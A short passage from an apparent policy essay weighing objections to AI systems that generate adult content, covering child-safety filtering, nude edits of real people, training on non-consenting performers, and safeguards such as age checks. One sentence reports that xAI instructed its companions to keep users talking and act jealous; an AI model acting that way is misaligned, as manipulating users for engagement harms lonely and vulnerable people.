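The best objection is that lawful and abusive material are hard to separate. Allowing adult nudity makes it harder to block sexual images of children, and a generator that can make nude images of fictional women can often make them of real women too. xAI also instructed its companions to keep people talking and even to act jealous, which could harm lonely users even when their use is legal. A generator may also have been trained on pictures of real performers who never agreed to that use.

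These objections justify demanding strong safeguards, which some companies will reasonably conclude they can't provide. A company that wants to offer adult content could verify ages, refuse sexual edits of photographs of real people, and test its filters before launch. It could also limit explicit material to text, which would rule out such edits, but it would still have to keep children out.
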